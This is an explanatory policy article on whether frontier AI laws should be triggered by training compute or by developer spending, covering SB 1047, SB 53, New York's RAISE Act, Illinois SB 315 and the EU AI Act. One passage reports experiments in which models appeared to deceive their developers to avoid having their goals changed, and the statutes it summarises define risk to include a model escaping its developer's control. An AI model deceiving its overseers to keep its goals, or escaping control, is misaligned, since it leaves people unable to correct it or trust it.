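# Regulating AI by Developer Type or by Model Capability

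## What it means to regulate the developer or the model

Lawmakers writing rules for advanced AI have to decide whom the rules bind. The rules can apply to anyone who builds a model with certain capabilities, or to organisations of a certain size, legal form or ownership, regardless of what they build. The choice matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a handful of organisations train at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. These organisations differ widely in their legal structure. Some are parts of publicly traded companies, some belong to a founder and a group of investors, one answers to a charity, and a few governments build their own models.

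Suppose that Google and OpenAI each train a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that the two models are equally dangerous if misused. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary publicly traded company. OpenAI's models come from a company whose directors are appointed by a nonprofit and whose charter names a public purpose as well as profit. If the danger lies in the model, the same rules should bind both developers regardless of their legal form. Treating them differently requires some reason to think that one kind of developer will handle the same model more carefully than the other, or that ordinary law already constrains one of them more effectively.

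### Trigger and content

A rule has a trigger, the condition that brings a developer or model under it, and content, the requirements it then imposes. Phrases like "regulating models" and "regulating companies" don't distinguish between the two.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have used a property of the model to determine when its rules applied, but imposed those rules on the developer. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added a computing cost of at least $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

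Whether a law is triggered by a model or by a company, the duties it imposes can apply to either one. A law could require any model above a compute threshold to pass a test for bioweapons knowledge before release, in which case both the trigger and the duty concern the model. With the same threshold, it could instead require a company that trains even one such model to screen its staff for saboteurs and guard its unpublished algorithms. Those duties would cover the whole company, including teams that never touch the model. A law with a spending threshold could make a company that exceeds it test every model it releases, including small ones, or could regulate only the company's security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the company to be the trigger, but they accept that a statute might attach company-wide duties to a compute trigger.

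So an objection to a rule's trigger is not by itself an objection to its content. Someone can think 10^26 operations is a bad threshold and still support requiring safety plans. Likewise, changing the trigger doesn't fix a problem with the content. If a foreign government steals a training method from a badly guarded lab, testing the lab's models would not have prevented the theft, whatever the threshold. To prevent it, the rule would have to require something different.

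### Capability-based and entity-based rules

A capability-based rule applies because of what a model can do. The rule can use a direct measure, such as the model's score on a test of dangerous skills, or a proxy, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Some authors call these rules "model-based".

An entity-based rule applies because of a characteristic of the organisation. The label covers several quite different things:

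- A size-based rule looks at revenue, spending or assets.
- A form-based rule looks at legal form or ownership: whether the developer is a nonprofit, has shares on a stock exchange, or belongs to a state.
- A by-name rule simply lists the organisations it covers, as some export controls do.

Nearly all AI proposals called "entity-based" single out developers by size rather than legal form. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover a nonprofit that spent $1.1 billion but not a listed company that spent $900 million and does not plan to exceed $1 billion this year. The variations they mention, a different sum or a threshold based on computing spending alone, also measure size. California's current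 law and those modelled on it combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, neither of which depends on legal form. The term "entity-based regulation" therefore does not imply that nonprofits are safer than listed companies, or the reverse.

Form-based rules already bind AI developers, but mostly through laws that weren't written for AI. American securities law is the clearest example. Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must publish a description of its business, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic did so on October 26, 2026, and its filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). OpenAI filed confidentially in June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then ruled out a listing in 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI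 safety fears mount*). The public could therefore read Anthropic's risk disclosures but not OpenAI's, for reasons unrelated to the capabilities of their models.

### Training compute

The commonest trigger in capability-based rules is training compute. To train a model is to adjust its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the training data. Every adjustment takes multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total count of them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (Engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second, and writers on AI policy sometimes confuse the two. A threshold of 10^26 is a total, not a speed.)

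For language models of the usual design there is a handy estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them used for every token, that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26 FLOP.

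That covers only the main training run, which engineers call pretraining. When legislators first took up compute thresholds, pretraining made up about 99 percent of the total. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the later stages, in which developers refine the model's behaviour and reasoning, at 10 to 20 percent. It is also unclear whether a new model's total should include the computation existing models use to write its training data, and how to count a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Statutes can and must settle these questions, but two states might do so differently.

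Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops in 2023, gave several reasons for using a training-compute threshold even though the worry is about what models can do. Toner also sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board at the time. For a given type of model, capability tends to rise with training compute, so new and possibly dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the models that took the most computation. Compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers without a written exemption. Another practical advantage is that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, whereas a test of dangerous skills needs a model to test.

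Training compute remains a proxy for capability. SB 1047's drafters chose 10^26 FLOP to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and no research finding shows that models become dangerous at that point. Toner and Fist expected compute thresholds to be useful but insufficient, partly because new methods might use compute differently and partly because developers would have a reason to count their compute in ways that kept them under the threshold. They compared this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers respond by splitting large payments into small ones. Supplementary measures discussed in the workshops included benchmark scores, the money or energy used to build a model, and how widely people use it. Benchmark scores come closest to measuring capability itself. Usage measures how much of society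 a failure could reach, which can be high even for a model that isn't at the frontier.

### Five types of developer

The relevant facts for a form-based rule are who owns the developer, who appoints its leaders, who may take the profit, and who can replace or sue the directors. The table outlines the usual answers, assuming American law for the first four types.

| Type | Owners | Who appoints the leaders | Who may take the profit | Who can replace or sue the directors | Example |
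| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed company | Shareholders, who trade their shares on an exchange | Shareholders elect the board, which picks the chief executive | Shareholders | Shareholders can do both | Alphabet |
| Private lab | Founders, staff and investors, whose shares do not trade on an exchange | Shareholders, often under contracts that reserve board seats for particular investors | Shareholders | Shareholders can do both | DeepSeek |
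| Nonprofit | Nobody | Usually the existing board | Nobody; any surplus stays with the mission | The board replaces its own members; the state attorney general can sue | OpenAI Foundation |
| Public-benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders | Shareholders, unless the charter gives the power to someone else | Shareholders | Shareholders; the public that is meant to benefit has no right to sue over the balance | Anthropic |
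| State developer | A government, wholly or in controlling part | Ministers or officials | The government | The government can dismiss them; outsiders can sue where the law allows suits against the state | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi |

The least familiar of these is the PBC. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial return, which directors of an ordinary company work for, against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. It presents the trust, a body of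 outsiders with no financial stake, as a remedy.

The nonprofit row also needs a caveat, because the OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate charity that controls a company, and the company sells the models. Nonprofits that train models in their own name tend to be much smaller. One example is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which released the OLMo family of open models.

### Developers that fit several types

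The table gives each type of developer its own row, but most leading developers belong in two or three.

A regulator can learn rather little about who controls a developer from the fact that it is listed. Anthropic is both a PBC and a listed company, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The trust holds a single share that elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold another share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Neither share carries any claim on profit. That belongs to the ordinary shares, which the public can buy and of which the founders own many, and to a non-voting class that goes mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Public shareholders therefore get part of the profit but, in practice,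 no say over who runs the company. The trust is peculiar to Anthropic, but unequal votes are common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

OpenAI Group, the company that builds OpenAI's models, is a public benefit corporation and, for now, a private lab, and a nonprofit controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors but that it is not alone in being able to dismiss them. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors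 the remaining 47. A charity therefore picks the board, while roughly three quarters of any gain goes to others. Whether a lighter rule for nonprofits would apply to the company depends on whether the drafter looks at who controls it or who profits from it.

State ownership is also a matter of degree. DeepSeek is a private Chinese lab controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, but state capital supplied 27 percent of its latest funding round, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The round raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615.5 billion, so the state investors in it bought between 4 and 5 percent of the company. That is far from state ownership, though state investors in China may have more influence than their stake suggests. Mistral, a private French lab, is a milder case. A European Commission fund co-led its €3 billion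 round in September 2026, and all the investors in that round together got at most about a seventh of the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). A rule for "state developers" would need its own threshold, which would be no more natural than 10^26 FLOP.

A developer's legal form can also change quickly, without any change in its models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight leading developers after OpenAI's restructuring and found two public benefit corporations (PBCs), Anthropic and OpenAI, and six ordinary for-profit companies. One of the six, Elon Musk's xAI, had been a benefit corporation until May 2024, when it amended its charter to drop that status. Anthropic was still private at the time of the comparison. DeepSeek may be the next to change. 刘 relays market reports that it plans to list its shares in 2027.

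## The proposal to regulate large AI developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for entity-based rules in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Ball wrote it before he joined the White House science office, which he has since left. Their paper is mainly about what should make a frontier AI law apply to a developer. They first argue against the two obvious triggers, training compute and dangerous properties of the model itself, and then propose that the law apply to developers that spend a great deal on AI research.

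### What training compute misses

A compute threshold makes the most sense if the computation spent on training mostly determines what a model can do. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason through a question before answering. On many tasks, o1 does better the longer it reasons. A count of training compute leaves out the computation used for this reasoning, called inference compute, because it happens when the model answers a question.

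The much smaller o1-mini, released alongside o1, outdid many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold. A few months later, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both fields. A law with the usual threshold could therefore have missed some of the best models of the day at programming, the skill that matters for cyberattacks.

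Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that raising inference compute, the compute used to run a model, to between 100 and 1,000 times the efficient level usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if it used that much more inference compute. The estimate is rough because it rests on experiments that researchers designed for other purposes. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count inference compute as well. That would be awkward in practice, because a developer finishes training before anyone knows how much inference compute users will use.

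Later results support the same conclusion. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a technique that let a Qwen model with only four billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini, purely by using more computation on each answer.

A developer can also divide a task among dozens or hundreds of small models that work in parallel, each of which may be far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is less dangerous than one large model.

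### Disputes over the count

A statute that uses training compute has to define which computation counts. The easier cases are computation used to generate training data with other models and computation used in runs that crash. The harder cases include an experimental training method that uses a lot of computation but turns out to add nothing, and a model that keeps adjusting its parameters after release as people use it. If all computation for those later adjustments counts as training, almost any popular model will eventually cross the threshold, and crossing it will no longer indicate that a model is especially capable.

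Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case of automated research in which a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The law could treat the second model as covered because a covered model discovered its design. But then the same might apply to a third model whose design the second one discovered, and it is unclear what should happen if human researchers did half the work.

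People who have tried to write counting rules disagree about much simpler questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended counting only the end-to-end training of a model and leaving out repeated computation and abandoned attempts. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) regard that as a loophole. They would count everything a project used, including abandoned attempts and any "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger DeepSeek model that V3 had partly learned from.

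In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pretraining compute. They point out that the statistical relationship between compute and performance is about pretraining, and that later stages then added at most 14 percent to the total. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a running total would be inconvenient to keep. This simplification was sensible in 2024, but it looks worse now that reinforcement learning uses a larger share of the compute and accounts for much of the improvement in reasoning.

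Even if these questions can be answered, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to adjust their methods to stay just under the line and regulators to respond by auditing training runs, with both sides putting a lot of work into a number that has little to do with safety.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute is a crude proxy but argue that it is still useful. Heim and Koessler would use it only to decide which models a regulator looks at. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. Mistakes are more acceptable in this initial filter than in a final judgement because, if the threshold catches a harmless model, the regulator can leave it alone once the developer has notified the government and tested it.

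For this job, compute has advantages that other measures lack. It can be estimated before training begins, and outsiders can check it. By Heim and Koessler's figures, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, a year at full speed. A cloud company renting out the chips could confirm a run of that size without seeing the developer's data or code. The exact counting method also mattered less than it might seem, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

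After the veto, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice, and they came to a similar view. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that no law use training compute alone, and say it may work best as a first screen, if lawmakers use it at all. The group received more than 60 responses to its draft. Some respondents called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, but everyone who commented on the thresholds acknowledged that they have significant flaws.

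The filter argument works well for harmless models above the compute threshold, but much less well for dangerous models below it, because those models never undergo the tests that would have exposed the danger. Heim and Koessler replied that a developer who cuts training compute to escape the rules will generally end up with a weaker, and so safer, model. They made that argument before o1, and reasoning models have since weakened it considerably. They did allow for this by recommending that regulators add other measures as compute became a worse guide to risk.

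### Triggers based on dangerous properties

Capability-based rules could instead drop the proxy and apply directly to any model that shows, for instance, a robust tendency to deceive people in harmful ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure and may still be changing. Researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence. In some experiments, models have appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers dispute whether this predicts how models will behave in ordinary use. One purpose of regulating frontier AI is to settle questions like these, so a law that can't apply until they are settled is not much help.

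If finding a dangerous property brings a company under regulation, the company also has an incentive not to look. This matters because the public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about dangerous capabilities. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because skipping a safety test doesn't lower a model's operation count. In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a cautiously drafted rule could cover any developer whose model clearly exhibits highly dangerous capabilities.

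Others still think capability is the right trigger. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a capability-based definition. That would stop the category from growing as computation gets cheaper, but it would not give developers a reason to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to require or run the tests, and would first need some other filter to decide whose models to test.

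### Risks that belong to no single model

Some of the worst things that could go wrong at an AI company do not depend on the properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a stolen training method, an unscreened saboteur, and a company that quietly abolishes the internal body meant to guard against such failures.

Internal deployment, where a developer uses a model itself without necessarily selling it, raises similar problems. A company might use a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the model and partly on the company's trading strategy, its staff and the other systems it connects to the model. Or a company might have one model that is very capable of acting on its own but lacks unpublished data about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Testing each model separately could miss what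 the two can do together.

These examples are good arguments for duties that cover the whole company, but weaker ones for a spending trigger, because a compute trigger could impose the same duties. Under that hybrid, once OpenAI had trained one model above the threshold, the rules would cover its small models and everything else it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the hybrid would bring many of the benefits they want, and call it a possible intermediate step. The remaining case for a spending trigger is narrower. No one would have to count operations, and the rules would cover a company that does a great deal of risky research without ever making one enormous training run.

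### The $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan chose annual research spending as the test for which developers to regulate, with $1 billion as an example threshold, because they expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models do. Legislators who know little about AI can understand a budget more easily than an algorithm. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and lets the government's few technical experts focus on the companies that matter most. Many American financial rules already depend on the size of the institution.

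Ball later put the idea into a draft federal statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) keeps the $1 billion figure but counts spending over the previous 36 months. This lowers the threshold to an average of about $333 million a year and makes it harder to avoid by shifting costs between years. Covered companies would have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of models.

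*Be It Enacted*, the post that introduced the draft in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, cites Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a developer that the trigger should cover. The company spends large sums on research and intends to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A revenue threshold would miss such a company while it had nothing to sell.

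Spending has measurement problems too. Someone has to separate frontier research from ordinary product work, and private labs don't generally publish their accounts. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may decide that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Ball's draft relies on standard accounting rules and audited financial statements, which a regulator can at least check. Disputes over the definition would involve companies that spend close to $1 billion a year on AI research, since any reasonable definition would cover a company that spends $20 billion.

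### Reporting without defining a "new model"

An entity-based trigger also allows duties that aren't tied to individual models. A law that requires a safety report for every new model must define "new model", which is difficult because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to new software. A broad definition would require a report for every small adjustment, while a narrow one could miss an important change.

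Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the company report at fixed intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or running, and which tests it used to look for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm, regardless of whether it described the decision as a new model, an update or a new way of running an old model.

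This partly fixes the incentive not to look, since a company that had done little testing would have to disclose that. Somebody still has to draw a line for what counts as "substantial". Ball's draft leaves much of that judgement to the company, which could set itself a lenient standard but must publish how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new tests.

Interval reports also avoid some trouble over the difference between a model and a system, which is the model together with the software around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that when a law is vague about this boundary, duties can fall on the wrong company, on two companies at once or on nobody. To address loose terminology, it recommends making sure that an identifiable entity bears each duty. A developer-wide rule does this for everything the developer itself builds and runs.

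### Evasion, small developers and dabblers

A company could try to split its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this tactic. Courts can disregard a sham separation between companies, labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and bank regulators check whether firms are under common control. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

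Ball's draft therefore adds together the spending of companies under common control, and counts 25 percent of the votes as control. As a side effect, a start-up that spent $20 million a year on frontier research would be a covered developer if Google held a quarter of its votes. Compute rules need a similar fix, and Casper and colleagues propose treating companies that formally collaborate on a model as a single developer.

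The spread of dangerous capabilities to small developers is a harder problem, as Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers of dangerous models. A second entity-based rule might work while there were few such developers. After that, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such restrictions a serious threat to personal liberty and doubt they would work without intensive international coordination. They are more confident about investing in defences, such as protecting critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate everything behind the frontier, but they still think the companies at the frontier would need rules of their own.

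This gap may appear soon. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost $100 million in computing to train, and a developer could train several of those in a year and still spend less than $1 billion.

In a 2026 response to the proposal, Goemans and colleagues add that outsiders can make a model more capable without having trained it. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate hacking system around Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in autumn 2025. A list of large AI developers would include Anthropic but not the hackers. They see entity-based governance as a foundation that also needs rules for the systems people build with models, and perhaps for cloud providers. They say it works poorly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and can become a box-ticking exercise. Licensing may also protect established companies from competitors. Nine of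 the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent is one of those established companies, so at least the last point runs against their employer's interest.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of entity-based triggers, and call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". They worry, among other things, that such a threshold would cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. This is a good objection to a test based on total revenue or number of employees, but it hardly applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, which counts only spending on advanced general-purpose AI. A supermarket chain with a chatbot project would fall well below that threshold.

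Their other worry is that small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown. This worry does apply to a spending threshold, because a company that built such a model while spending less than $1 billion a year would fall outside the rule.

### Silence on legal form

The proposal doesn't depend on a developer's legal form. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss whether a nonprofit or a public-benefit corporation would manage the risks better than a listed company, and their examples don't suggest that it would. For instance, a spy can steal a training method from a nonprofit as easily as from a listed company.

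Ball's test for common control can group a charity with a company. Under the test, the right to appoint a majority of a company's board counts as control, and the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group. Any frontier research spending by the Foundation would therefore be added to the company's.

Legal form could still affect enforcement. The draft would have the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforce the rules, but its ordinary powers do not cover most genuine charities. A nonprofit that spent $1 billion training models in its own name would have the same duties as Google, but the agency might be unable to enforce them against it unless Congress extended the agency's powers.

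## California, New York, Illinois and EU laws on frontier AI

The laws that now bind frontier developers start from training compute, the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to replace. California, New York and Illinois combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The European Union has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test, and its officials can add or exempt individual models. In all four places, the main safety duties are the same for a listed company, a private lab, a nonprofit and a public-benefit corporation (PBC). A few smaller provisions depend on the developer's type of organisation.

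### Two thresholds in three states

California was the first of the three states to enact a frontier AI law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A frontier developer is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

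An early New York State Senate version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. It also covered any model made from one of these by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. The amending bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) has neither provision and repeats California's definitions almost word for word. The governor signed the Senate's copy of that bill on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027.

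The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026, uses the same two thresholds. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, though some duties begin a year later, as Latham & Watkins explain in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

All three statutes count compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, which is broader than the pretraining-only count Heim and Koessler preferred. The statutes don't mention failed runs, compute that other models use to generate training data, or inference compute. A small reasoning model like o1-mini, or a distilled model that has learned many of a frontier model's skills, could still fall below the threshold.

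The revenue test has a lag. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. A company whose revenue multiplies within a year could therefore release several powerful models under the lighter rules.

### What the thresholds require

The three states' laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

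Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basics such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois they may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

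Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release a model, protect its parameters from theft and manage the risks of using it internally. Their release reports must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

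Some of these duties concern the company's governance and security, so the states' approach is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan called an intermediate step, which combines a compute trigger with company-wide duties. The states' version is narrow because the framework only has to cover the developer's frontier models. It might not cover two smaller models that are dangerous in combination.

In all three statutes, the civil penalties for breaking the safety rules apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these provisions, although California lets the developer's safety staff sue over retaliation.

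A company like Safe Superintelligence, with nothing released or on sale, would have very few obligations under this arrangement. It wouldn't have to publish a release report, write a framework or send the state any summaries of internal-use risks, even though nearly all of its risk would come from internal use.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit for large frontier developers, starting January 1, 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the audit mainly checks compliance and each developer writes its own framework, a developer could pass by following a framework that commits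 it to little.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its stricter duties for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if the model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria for designation include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, and how many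 businesses and people use it. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

The EU therefore uses compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended, as a first filter. Unlike the American states, it can also bring a model like o1-mini under its rules by designating it, provided EU officials notice the model and have enough evidence to act. Under the Act's preamble, the compute total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the same model could have a higher official total in Europe than in California.

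Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. A company with no revenue has the same duties as Google. Size affects the maximum fine, which is the greater of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

### Where the type of developer matters

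The table compares how the four laws treat affiliates and three kinds of developer that might expect an exemption.

| Law | Affiliates | Universities | Nonprofits | Open-weight developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Revenue counts towards the $500 million | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
| New York, RAISE | Same | Exempt for academic research, if accredited and in New York | No exemption | No exemption |
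| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
| EU AI Act | No revenue test | No general exemption, but models solely for scientific research are outside the Act | No exemption | Exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |

An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A start-up with no sales can therefore be a large frontier developer if a big company controls it. The state laws don't set a percentage of votes that counts as control, while Ball's draft sets it at 25 percent. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. The OpenAI Foundation is clearly an affiliate of OpenAI because it controls the company.

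New York's university exemption is the clearest rule based on developer type in the four laws. California has no equivalent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's exemption also covers Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. It wouldn't protect a Massachusetts university that offered a model in New York, or a New York university's work outside academic research. The EU's research exemption depends on the model's purpose, so companies can use it too.

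New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement of who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone who has a stake of 5 percent or more, or had one in the past five years, while a publicly traded developer only has to list owners of 50 percent or more. The rules probably differ because American securities law already requires large shareholders in listed companies to disclose their holdings.

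Anthropic is now publicly listed, so its first filings can use the easier rule on disclosing owners. OpenAI, as a private lab, has to name owners with smaller stakes. Based on OpenAI's October 2025 figures, these would include the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. Neither statute specifies whether votes alone, such as the 50.1 percent held by the Anthropic founders' company, count as a 50 percent "interest". Both companies have the same duties to assess catastrophic risk.

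Nonprofits might also cross the revenue threshold sooner than other developers with the same budget, though the drafters probably didn't intend this. In American accounting, a charity's donations count as revenue, but the money a company raises by selling new shares does not. None of the state laws defines gross revenue. If regulators follow ordinary accounting, a nonprofit that received $700 million in gifts could be a large frontier developer, while a private lab that raised the same amount from investors would not.

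The New York and Illinois definitions of "person" end with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that neither law covers government bodies.

### Five developers under three triggers

The five developers below are invented. The three triggers are training compute above 10^26 FLOP, the same compute threshold combined with $500 million in annual revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold of $1 billion in annual spending on advanced AI research.

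| Developer | Largest training run | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | $1 billion research spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed conglomerate | 1.5 × 10^26 | $80 billion | $600 million | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Private lab with no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Nonprofit releasing open weights | 4 × 10^25 | $300 million, from donations | $250 million | Missed | Missed | Missed |
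| PBC with large sales | 10^27 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small firm adapting an open model | 10^23, added to someone else's model | $20 million | $5 million | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The PBC is the only developer that all three triggers cover. The compute trigger covers the private lab only because the lab did one enormous training run. If the lab had spread its $2 billion over many smaller experiments, only the spending trigger would have covered it. The conglomerate, by contrast, trained a frontier model on a budget that Ball and Ramakrishnan would regard as too small to regulate, even though it has more than enough money to comply.

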